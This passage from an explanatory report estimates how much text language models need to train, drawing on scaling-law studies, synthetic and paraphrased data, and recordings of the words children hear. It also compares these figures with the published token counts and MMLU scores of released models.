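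Xu and colleagues also tried another form of regularisation, in which the model trains on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. They estimate that, when added to strong weight decay, this is worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. It lowered the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317 nats. On other tests, the most striking change was a rise from 45 to 55 percent on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but guessing gives 50 percent, so neither model did much better than chance.

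*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) keeps the additive form of the Chinchilla law but counts each extra token, whether from repetition or a paraphrase, as a fraction of a fresh one. Its formula for repetition has the same shape as the older one by Muennighoff and others, but R*, which was constant in that formula, now shrinks as the model grows and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises.

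The table gives R*, the most that unlimited extra training can add, as a multiple of the original corpus. The values are calculated from the published constants for 20 unique tokens per parameter. The experiments covered models with 14 to 600 million parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

| Parameters | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
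| 3 billion | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

If this is right, small experiments greatly overstate what large models can gain from the same methods. But the law seems to underestimate the value of repetition in the one large run that can test it. In that run, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The law implies that this was worth about 120 billion fresh tokens, while the older formula implies 164 billion and the measured loss about 150 billion. The difference in training text could account for some of this gap. Qin and colleagues' larger models may also have been under-regularised, which would make repetition look less useful as models grow. They tried weight decay only up to 1.6, while Kim and colleagues found that a 600-million-parameter model with little text needed 3.2.

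The laws disagree even more about very large corpora. For an infinitely large model with strong weight decay, SoftQ gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is the number of unique tokens in billions. At a trillion unique tokens, that is 1.25 nats, while the middle values of Kim and colleagues' constants give about 2.1. Losses measured with different tokenizers are not strictly comparable, but 1.25 is far below the irreducible loss in every Chinchilla fit described earlier. This makes SoftQ less convincing for large corpora than for small ones.

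Neither of the new laws allows for loss that rises with further epochs. According to Qin and colleagues, *Prescriptive scaling laws for data constrained training* (May 2026) allows for it by adding an overfitting penalty that depends on model size.

### Rewriting a corpus

A paraphrase states the same content in new words, so a model can't learn it just by memorising the original wording. Qin and colleagues used SmolLM2, a small open model, to rewrite each document in up to 16 versions, in styles such as a question-and-answer list or a table. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrasing worked better than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters and worse for those with more than about 190 million.

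Earlier studies were more favourable. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) found that paraphrased web pages made training about three times faster, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found a five- to tenfold speedup from a mixture with about 30 percent paraphrased text. Both figures measure the reduction in tokens processed during training and don't establish how small the original corpus could be.

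*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate new text without an outside model. The method searches the corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it, and trains a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. The model then writes new documents related to those in the corpus. For example, given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay that discussed espresso machines and beans.

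They tested this with 3-billion-parameter models that each trained on 200 billion tokens. One model made 20 passes over a corpus of 10 billion unique tokens and averaged 47.7 percent on six question-answering tests. Another made 12.5 passes over the same corpus, also trained on 75 billion generated tokens, and averaged 50.0 percent. A third, which had 200 billion unique tokens, averaged 53.2 percent. Adding the generated text therefore gave 42 percent of the gain from having 20 times as much real text.

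With 50 billion unique tokens and a trillion processed tokens, the share was 48 percent, although the comparison model had only about ten times as much unique text and read it about twice. A revised version of the paper adds a 6-billion-parameter model and gives a maximum of about 60 percent. Loss improved less than accuracy in the larger 3-billion-parameter experiment, where the generated text recovered only about a sixth of the available improvement in perplexity on held-out web pages.

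The 42 percent is a share of the accuracy gain, not of the text saved. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of unique tokens, recovering that share is equivalent to having 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much text. This is probably an overestimate, because four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. The best model would therefore have scored almost as high with 50 billion unique tokens, five times the original corpus. Replacing 20 with 5 gives 5^0.42, or only about twice as much text.

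Generated text also introduces errors, so a model learning facts from it sees some false statements. An automated check found factual mistakes in 15 percent of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 9 percent in the larger one, compared with 2 percent of the real ones. Yang and colleagues also found that doubling the model's size, without generated text, raised average accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points from their method.

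### Small corpora written by large models

Two projects from 2023 made generated text popular as training data. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. The collection has roughly half a billion tokens. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on it learned to write fluent stories several paragraphs long, with almost perfect grammar. Models ten times larger trained on general text could rarely keep a passage coherent. The small models succeeded because the stories' vocabulary and subject matter were narrow, so the result gives a token count for writing simple stories rather than for English in general.

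In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar and others described phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it on 6 billion tokens of carefully selected code and web text and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model made about eight passes over this data, processing a little over 50 billion tokens in total. It solved 50.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Before the final training on less than 200 million tokens of exercises, it had solved 29 percent. The exercises had the same form as the test problems, so part of this gain may not extend to other kinds of programming.

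Phi-1's total of 7 billion unique tokens leaves out the text GPT-3.5 needed to learn programming before it could write the textbooks. OpenAI has not published how much text it used for GPT-3.5. If it used only as much as GPT-3 was trained on, about 240 billion different tokens, including that text raises phi-1's total to 247 billion, or 35 times as much. The paraphrasing experiments also leave out the text used to train the model that did the paraphrasing. SmolLM2 had been trained on about 11 trillion tokens, while the largest corpus it paraphrased for Qin and colleagues had at most 30 billion.

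The right count depends on the question. A company short of text can leave out the teacher's tokens, because the teacher already exists and can write for any number of students. A linguist who wants to know whether a corpus contains enough evidence to learn a language has to include them, because the teacher may have put knowledge into the small corpus that a learner could not have found in ordinary text of the same size. The BabyLM rules fall between the two, since they count the generated words but not the teacher's training text.

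A teacher model also limits how capable its students can become. Yang and colleagues cite *BeyondWeb* (2025), which found teacher-written text up to seven times as effective as real text. They also cite other work in which the students' gains levelled off near the teacher's ability. Small generated corpora can therefore reduce the amount of text needed to train a capability that some model already has, but they are poor evidence of how much text a new capability will require.

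### Training on cellular automata

Generating useful training data does not require a trained teacher. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began training on patterns that contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to the same rule. Their grid was 12 by 12, and each cell had one of ten states. A cell's next state depended on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A tiny neural network with random parameters set the rule, and each sequence used a new network.

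The researchers turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token and trained language models to predict the next one. To predict well, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it. They left out sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too simple. After training the models on 164 million of these tokens, the researchers discarded the parts that handle specific tokens and trained the rest on text in the usual way.

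Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learned faster after this preparation. In the largest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages ended with about 6 percent lower perplexity than an unprepared model. It reached the unprepared model's final loss with 1.6 times fewer tokens, even counting the automaton tokens. This saved about 37 billion tokens of text, or over 200 for each automaton token. Preparing a model with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less.

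The improvement on reasoning tests was smaller. A 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9 percent of school mathematics problems when allowed 32 attempts at each, up from 36.6 percent. Lee and colleagues trace most of the benefit to the attention layers, the parts of a Transformer that relate each token to earlier ones. This fits the idea that training on automata teaches a model to find and use patterns in the preceding text. It can't teach the model facts such as Dante's birthplace, so the amount of text needed to learn rare facts should stay about the same.

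### Combining the savings

The experiments measure their savings against different baselines, which determine whether the savings can be multiplied.

| Method | Saving | Compared with | Corpora tested, unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | About 3.4-fold | One pass over fresh text | 44 billion in the largest comparison |
| Strong weight decay | 2.1-fold | Tuned repetition | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
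| Weight decay and five-model ensemble | 3.75-fold | Tuned repetition | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
| Hidden input tokens | About 1.3-fold | Repetition with strong weight decay | 100 to 400 million |
| Bootstrapped documents | Roughly 2- to 3.5-fold | 20 passes | 10 and 50 billion |
| Cellular automata | 1.3- to 1.6-fold | One pass without preparation | 4 to 98 billion |

Weight decay and ensembles improve on a baseline that already repeats its text, so their savings can be multiplied by the saving from repetition. The ensemble figure already includes weight decay, so the two listed figures can't be multiplied together. Ensembles alone add a factor of about 1.8. Hiding input tokens saves more text on top of weight decay, but it also works by limiting memorisation, and Xu and colleagues did not test it with ensembles.

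The benefits of bootstrapped documents and stronger weight decay probably overlap. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings for all their models, so the model that read its corpus 20 times did not get the stronger weight decay that repetition requires. Better settings might have raised its score and reduced the gain from generated documents. The benefits of repetition and paraphrasing overlap too, since both draw on the same documents and each becomes less useful as training goes on. Qin and colleagues leave combining the two for later work.

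The savings from cellular automata are the most likely to multiply with those from the other methods, because the automata prepare the model before it is trained on any text. But Lee and colleagues trained their models on the text for only one epoch, and some of the advantage could disappear over several. Multiplying the savings from four epochs, a five-model ensemble, hidden tokens and automata gives a total of about 25-fold, but none of these experiments combined all four. The figures for ensembles and hidden tokens also come from corpora of no more than 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3.

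## How many words a person learns from

People learn to talk, read and reason from a few hundred million words at most. Models would still need far more text than that, even if the savings above multiplied together to the full 25-fold. The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody has counted every word a person hears, and because writers compare different people with different models.

### Recording what children hear

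Researchers usually measure a child's language input with a small recorder that the child wears for a day. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations Track Spoken Language Convergence to Adult Models* (2026) describes recordings from 34 children with hearing loss, who wore the recorder in a special shirt. It picked up their own voices and the speech around them. Families switched it on when the child woke up, and the recordings lasted 15.7 hours on average. Twenty of the children were recorded only once. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, 2023) describes a much larger collection, with over 40,000 hours of audio from children aged two months to four years, though that is still only about two and a half days per child.

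Estimating a yearly total from a few days of data requires several assumptions. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) combined four studies, some of which counted words and others only utterances. For most of the studies, it assumed infants are awake for 9 hours a day. It put the average word at 400 milliseconds and the average utterance in families of high socioeconomic status at 4.43 words. It also assumed that 64 percent of the speech these children hear is addressed to them.

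Suppose a recording in such a home has 400 utterances, or 1,772 words, addressed to the child each hour. Adding overheard speech brings this to about 2,770 words an hour, or 9.1 million a year if the child is awake for 9 hours a day. If the child is awake for 12 hours, the total is 12.1 million. If overheard speech doesn't count, the total for 9 hours a day is 5.8 million.

Denser recordings require fewer assumptions. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days, using cameras and microphones in the main living areas. Software detected speech, transcribed it and checked the video for the infant. In the eight homes analysed fully, it found between 1,460 and 6,169 hours per home with both speech and the infant present. Some homes had more recordings than others, but the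 share of recorded time also varied, from 23 to 60 percent.

These hours are made up of minutes that contain some speech, so they don't convert directly into words. At 400 milliseconds a word, 6,169 hours of unbroken speech would be 56 million words, but the real total in that home is presumably much lower. Speech outside the home would add to it.

The transcripts are rough. Raviv and colleagues report a word error rate of 51 percent between software and human transcribers, though two human transcribers differed almost as much, at 49 percent. The word counts are more reliable than the wording, with a correlation of 0.84 between software and human counts.

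The project also found that homes differ substantially in how often particular words occur, and that occasional sampling misses these differences. Thin sampling may not distort an average over many children much. It is more likely to distort estimates of the least that any child hears, because a child recorded on one quiet day can look like a child who hears very little.

### Bounds up to the age of 20

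Frank's 2023 article gives rough bounds for the language a person takes in:

| Language environment | Words a month | By age 5 | By age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little speech, no reading | 100,000 | 6 million | 30 million |
| Much speech, no reading | 1 million | 60 million | 200 million |
| Much speech and much reading | over 1 million | – | 400 million |

The last row assumes a person reads two or three 100,000-word books a week for much of a 10- to 15-year period. This adds about 10 million words a year, so even a keen reader gets roughly as many words from speech as from books.

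The monthly bounds are plausible amounts of speech. At 400 milliseconds a word, a million words a month takes about 3 hours and 40 minutes of continuous speech a day, and 100,000 words takes 22 minutes. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank keeps the same monthly range and approximates the total a three-year-old has heard as 24 million words. That is about 1,800 words an hour over 12 waking hours a day.

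The figures for age 20 are less certain. Bergelson's recordings stop at age four and the Princeton recordings stop a little earlier, so the estimates rely on the assumption that teenagers hear about as much speech each month as toddlers do.

### From a thousandfold to a millionfold

Frank estimated in 2023 that language models train on three to five orders of magnitude more language than people learn from. The low end compares GPT-3's corpus of 500 billion tokens with the 400 million words a well-read adult has encountered, a ratio of 1,250. The high end compares Chinchilla's roughly 1 trillion tokens with the 6 million words of a five-year-old who hears little speech, a ratio of about 170,000.

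Patel gets a larger figure in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference "close to a million fold", but the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens and is 50,000 at 10 trillion. Patel also counts each word as one token. At 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day, an 18-year-old has met about 210 million words, which is closer to 260 million tokens.

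The table compares people and models in tokens, at 0.8 words per token. It shows how many times more tokens GPT-3 processed than each person, and how many times more the German and English model described earlier processed in its first training phase.

| Person | Tokens | GPT-3 (300 billion) | German and English model (23 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little speech | 7.5 million | 40,000 | 3.1 million |
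| Five-year-old, much speech | 75 million | 4,000 | 310,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, little speech, no reading | 37.5 million | 8,000 | 610,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, much speech and reading | 500 million | 600 | 46,000 |

The ratio varies by up to 67-fold with the choice of person and by 77-fold with the choice of model, which together account for the whole range from 600 to 3.1 million. Converting words to tokens is less reliable for speech than for web pages. Frank's 24 million words of transcribed talk around children came to about 47 million tokens, while the usual conversion gives 30 million.

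The gap is also a poor measure of efficiency, because people and models have not reached the same level of ability. It grew 77-fold from GPT-3 to the German and English model because developers chose to use more text, so the growth doesn't mean that a model now needs 77 times as much text to do what GPT-3 did.

### Words are worth more to older children

A ratio of totals treats every word a person hears as equally useful. Frank's 2026 paper tested this with repeated parental reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to

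t^κ,

where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If a child hears speech at a steady rate and every word heard is worth the same, κ is 1. Frank estimated average values between 10.6 and 13.3. From 18 to 24 months, a child's total input grows by a third. With a κ of 10.6, the odds of saying a given word then rise 21-fold.

He also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech around children. The corresponding measure for individual words stayed around 1 in the models. Each doubling of the text removed about 20 percent of the remaining excess loss, whether the corpus was small or large. If children's learning accelerates while models' learning doesn't, the difference in efficiency grows with age, and no fixed ratio converts a child's words into a model's tokens.

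The fit doesn't establish why children speed up. Children's memory and processing improve as they mature, and they can use words they know to work out new ones. Parents' reports of speech partly reflect how well a child can talk, as well as which words the child knows. Frank thinks it unlikely that children speed up because the speech they hear gradually becomes simpler or better ordered, since parents don't usually tune their language closely to a child's level and ordering text by difficulty hasn't helped models.

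### A head start from evolution

One objection to the comparison is that a newborn isn't a blank slate, while a new language model starts with random parameters. Some psychologists think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events. If so, the words a child hears account for only part of the child's abilities.

Dubey and others (2018) showed how much prior knowledge can matter in a simple platform video game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, disguised the surfaces and ladders that players could use, made things with the same function look different, and turned gravity sideways. Most of these changes slowed people down when made one at a time. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted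 to memorising moves. The researchers also tested a learning program that had never relied on such knowledge, using a smaller, related game. Hiding what objects were or what they were for hardly affected the program, but it learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

The experiment supports the claim that people look like fast learners partly because they already know a lot. It gives weaker support to the claim that evolution supplied that knowledge, because nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, and players could have learned about ladders and falling during childhood. The slowdown was only about tenfold, but players still had their general sense of space, causes and the persistence of objects, so the full effect of prior knowledge could be larger.

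Patel replies that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, the genome holds only 750 megabytes, the figure Cotra used.) Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, and that people still do the equivalent of training parameters within their lifetimes.

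This rules out inheriting anything like a trained model, but useful inborn knowledge could be much smaller. The Swaddle's *Kids' Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* reports that the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and his colleagues estimated that mastering a native language means storing about 1.5 megabytes of information by age 18. The genome has room for 500 times that much, but it can't contain most of what a speaker knows about a language, since vocabulary differs from one language to the next. An expectation that hidden objects still exist, or that sentences have a nested structure, might take very little space and greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs.

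Patel also replies that, whatever the genome provides, pretraining should have given models their own head start, yet they still need a lot of data for each further skill. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a model produce hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. The contrast is less sharp when a model learns from its prompt instead of by changing its parameters. A large model can often use unfamiliar software after reading the documentation once. But it acquired that ability from vastly more text than any person has read, and it loses what it learned once the documentation leaves its context.

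### What the senses add

Children also see, touch and hear the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that counting sensory experience would raise a person's total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, the German and English model's 23 trillion tokens are only 230 times as many.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, made a stronger version of this argument in lecture slides from 2024. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, and got 1.15 million gigabytes. That is 57 times as much as a corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each. But Koch and others (2006) measured signals in guinea pig retinas and estimated a rate for people that works out to about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. At that rate, the child has taken in about 144,000 gigabytes,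 three times the size of the German and English model's 23 trillion tokens. Much of this is redundant, because both eyes see nearly the same scene and the scene changes little from one second to the next.

Sensory data can help with first words. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes a model that learned from video recorded by one child's head-mounted camera. Across 22 words, the model correctly picked which of four images showed the object over 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did poorly on "hand" because most of the training images for that word came from a beach and also showed sand.

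More video hasn't yet given models a child's abilities. The newer EgoBabyVLM test used about 1,000 hours of footage from cameras on the heads of infants and toddlers. Models that did well on tidier data fell far short of expectations, according to a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*. A thousand hours is less than three months of a toddler's waking life, so the test is a hard one. It can't establish whether the models lacked sensory data or the means to learn from it.

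People who lack a sense provide better evidence. Byrnes believes vision makes up more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain, though he hasn't checked the figure. He points out that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly needed. If he is right about the figure, people can lack nearly all of the raw data in LeCun's calculation and still have general intelligence, so the volume of sensory data can't explain why people need so few words.

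Patel extends the argument to deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading. He says they take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent, but he cites no measurements. Signed conversation is also language input, which a count of spoken words excludes.

In all of these cases, the person still has some experience beyond words. A deafblind child can touch objects, move around and communicate with people about things nearby. A small amount of the right experience could matter more than years of video.

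### One person's knowledge and everyone's

Capability thresholds also differ between people and models. Developers expect one model to answer questions about medicine, law, chemistry and programming, often in many languages. No person knows all of that or could read all the material on it in a lifetime.

The fairer comparison for such a model is with the combined reading of many specialists. Suppose there are 10,000 specialities and each takes ten years of reading at Frank's rate of 10 million words a year. That makes a trillion words, or 1.25 trillion tokens. The German and English model's 23 trillion tokens are 18 times that total, and 46,000 times what one well-read twenty-year-old has taken in. The number of specialities is illustrative, and fields share some reading, so the true total could be quite different. Even so, a large part of the gap between the model and one person could come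 from training models to cover more subjects.

This explanation doesn't work for abilities that nearly every speaker has. In the grammar experiments described earlier, models trained on about as many words as a child hears did worse than people on the same sentences.

### An existence proof

People show that it is possible to reach general competence in a language from at most a few hundred million words. Piantadosi estimates that a learner has to store 1.5 megabytes of information about the language. The input is ample for this, since even someone who has heard only 30 million words needs to retain less than half a bit per word.

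That learner has a human brain at birth, a body and other people to talk to, so the human figure doesn't show that a model trained only on text could learn as much from the same number of words. It certainly isn't the amount current models require. A forecaster can use it as a reason to think that better learning methods are possible, but can't use it to predict when anyone will find them or how much computation they will take.

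The number of words a child hears isn't the minimum that people need, either. Frank points out that children who hear far less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. If 6 million words by the age of five are enough for that, children don't need most of the 60 million that others hear to do it, although the extra words may well help with vocabulary.

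## Token counts of released models

Released models, unlike people, provide evidence about the learners that developers can build. When a developer publishes how much text a model processed in training, anyone can test the model to find out which language capabilities that much text was enough to produce.

### Models with published counts

The table gives scores on MMLU, the 57-subject exam described earlier. Each model's prompt included five solved questions. GPT-3's score comes from Hendrycks and others, who published the exam in 2020. Google announced its 540-billion-parameter language model in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022), and its paper on the model gives the token count and score. The sizes and token counts of the V4 models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a page by the model-hosting company FriendliAI, reproduces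 DeepSeek's own scores.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Used per token | Pretraining tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 0.3 trillion | 43.9% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | all | 0.78 trillion | 69.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline model | 2024 | 7 billion | all | 2.6 trillion | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | over 14.8 trillion | 87.8% |
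| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 90.1% |

The figure for V3.2 is a minimum because DeepSeek made that model by training DeepSeek-V3 further. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, gives 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3.

The DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, and each token passes through only a few of them. V4-Pro uses only 3 percent of its parameters for each token, so it stores as much as a very large model but takes far less compute to train and run.

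OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish pretraining token counts for their current leading models, so this record does not include them. Published totals can also lack important detail about the data. In its V4 model card, DeepSeek describes the 33 trillion pretraining tokens only as public information from the internet and material licensed from other parties, which isn't enough to work out how many are unique.

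### Upper bounds on what a score requires

If a model reached a score after processing D tokens, then D tokens of that text were enough for that model. The smallest D among all models that have reached the score is therefore an upper bound on the fewest tokens any learner would need, which could be much lower. Models that fall short don't give a lower bound, because another model might reach the score with the same text.

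Hendrycks and others estimated that experts would get 89.8 percent on MMLU. They used the 95th percentile of real test-takers for the exams where they could find it and guessed the rest, so no group of people got this score. Paid workers without special training took the test and got 34.5 percent.

GPT-3 outscored the paid workers in 2020 after training on 300 billion tokens, so matching their score takes at most that many. In 2024, a small model that Penedo and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu came within a point of the workers' score after 38 billion tokens. Better text had lowered the upper bound roughly eightfold, even though the model had a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

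V4-Pro gives a bound of 33 trillion tokens for the expert score. This is over a hundred times GPT-3's total, so which humans a model is compared with matters as much here as in the comparisons with children. The bound is also about 1/700 of the Direct Approach's figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens for imitating people across 20,000 tokens of text.

The bound for experts is lower if training after pretraining is allowed. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 90.8 percent for R1, which it had made from V3 by reinforcement learning (training on the outcomes of the model's own attempts at tasks). R1's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, less than half of V4-Pro's. V4-Pro showed that pretraining alone could be enough, but it didn't lower the bound on pretraining tokens.

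A bound doesn't have to fall as models improve, because developers don't usually try to minimise tokens. Four years after Google announced PaLM, it still has the lowest token count of any model in the table that scored 66 percent or more. Llama 3 8B processed 19 times as many tokens and scored lower.

### Model size and deliberate overtraining

PaLM has nearly 70 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, which probably explains most of that difference. The refitted Chinchilla law gives PaLM an excess loss of 0.133 nats. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size term alone is 0.173 nats, so under the law no amount of training data would let it match PaLM's loss on the same kind of text. Yet NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 70.3 percent on MMLU, a point above PaLM, presumably because its text was better chosen.

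Training cheaper models on more text also loosens the bound, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network, about a third of V4-Pro's total, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens. By DeepSeek's account, its knowledge, reasoning and coding are comparable to V4-Pro's. V4.1-Flash alone would give an upper bound of 45 trillion tokens for these abilities, but V4-Pro reached about the same level with 33 trillion. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since some of the 45 trillion tokens represent images rather than text.

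Architecture can lower the bound even when the text stays the same. *EMO* (2026), a study of mixtures of experts, trained a conventional mixture as a baseline on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. The baseline consistently outperformed OLMoE, an earlier open model trained on 5 trillion tokens from the same corpus. Both models use about a billion parameters per token, but the baseline has 14 billion in total and OLMoE has 7 billion. *EMO* attributes the improvement to design changes, such as a block of parameters that every token uses. The extra size presumably helped too.

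A final score also does not show when the model reached it. V4-Pro may have passed 89.8 percent well before the end of its training. A developer who tested versions saved during training could publish a tighter bound with little extra work, although a saved version can score lower than a model whose training was planned to end at that point.

### Leaked questions and borrowed ability

Leaked test questions are a more serious confounder than those so far, which only make a bound looser. Leaks can make the bound wrong, at least for the capability the test is supposed to measure. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. At 100 tokens each, they total 1.4 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of V4-Pro's training text, so a copy is easy to overlook. A model that would score 88 percent on fresh questions would score 89.2 percent if it had memorised a tenth of the exam.

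The evidence on filters described earlier suggests that copied questions don't explain most of the differences in MMLU scores between training corpora. But a bound that depends on the last two points of a score is much more sensitive to them. New or private tests reduce this problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports improvements of 5 to 10 percent over V4-Pro on evaluations its developers had held out, which is better evidence of a real gain than another point on a public exam.

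A distilled model learns from another model's outputs, but its token count leaves out the tokens used to train that teacher model. The count therefore doesn't bound how many tokens the first model with that ability would need. The same is true of models trained on the small corpora written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes distillation within a single project. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics and programming, first to imitate good examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then had one model generate its own text and trained that model to match the probabilities the specialists assigned to each next token. The 33 trillion tokens don't include the text used in any of these steps.

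That omission doesn't affect the MMLU scores in the table because they come from base models, which developers test before the later training. For most demanding tasks, such as writing a working program over many steps, developers publish scores only for the finished model. A bound based on such a score has to include the tokens used in later training, which are hard to count.

### Text from reinforcement learning

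In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text. A developer gives it tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each task several times, with a long chain of reasoning each time, and the program scores the attempts. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable.

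These tokens carry far less information than tokens in a book. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates the difference. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a new model can learn at most that much from each token of ordinary text. As the model gets better at predicting text, each token provides less new information, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

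A mark of pass or fail gives at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. The number of tokens in an attempt therefore determines how much the model can learn from each one:

| Training | Tokens generated or read | Most information available |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, later | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reasoning problems | over 10,000 | 1 bit |
| Long software tasks | over 1 million | 1 bit |

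Ord based the third row on DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem from a mathematics competition and whose next version used about 23,000. The last row is more of a guess, based on tests in which OpenAI's o3 model could use about 16 million tokens per task, though it may have read most of them rather than written them. AI companies rarely publish the lengths of their training attempts.

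A pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit on average, and only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 90 percent of the time, the average mark carries 0.47 bits, and at 99 percent it carries 0.08. So training a model to do reliably what it can already do fairly well takes more attempts per bit.

Giving a model a billion bits of information takes about 330 million tokens of ordinary text, at 3 bits per token. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, so giving the same information through marks takes at least 10 trillion generated tokens if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and at least a quadrillion if each is a million tokens long. Adding generated tokens to the pretraining count would therefore make the total much larger, but the total would be a poor measure of how much the model had learned.

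Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, assuming it has 10¹² parameters and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model could store 3 bits per training token. OpenAI has confirmed neither number, and a parameter can't store 30 bits of knowledge in practice, which weakens the check. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the model could store only 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times the most information per token that reinforcement learning can provide on the shorter tasks.

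As Ord points out, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, whether an attempt succeeded is more useful to learn than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which hardly matters for any task. A score for partial success could carry more than 1 bit. Distillation from specialist models also avoids the bottleneck, because the student model gets a set of probabilities at every token.

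Pretraining on text about everything improves a model even on subjects its developers never considered, but Ord suspects that reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on the tasks they chose. If he is right, a high score after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of a general capability than the same score from a base model. The upper bound would then apply to little beyond the test.

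### Tasks written by experts

Experts write some of the tasks, each consisting of a problem and a way to mark the answers. If experts write 100,000 tasks of 500 tokens each, their text totals 50 million tokens, about as many as a few hundred long books. If the model makes 500 attempts at each task and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces another 500 billion tokens.

Either number could go into a total. The experts' 50 million tokens are unique human text, and each task may have taken hours to write, but they are too few to change a rounded pretraining count. The 500 billion tokens are more than GPT-3 processed in training, but they repeat similar reasoning about the same 100,000 problems. The smaller number is relevant to forecasting a shortage of human text, and the larger one to estimating the cost of computation.

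Experts don't have to write the training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes all the substantive changes in the model's later training to its data. Automated pipelines produced this data by generating tasks and the environments for attempting them. DeepSeek found that the model still lagged behind much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

### A forecast from 2020

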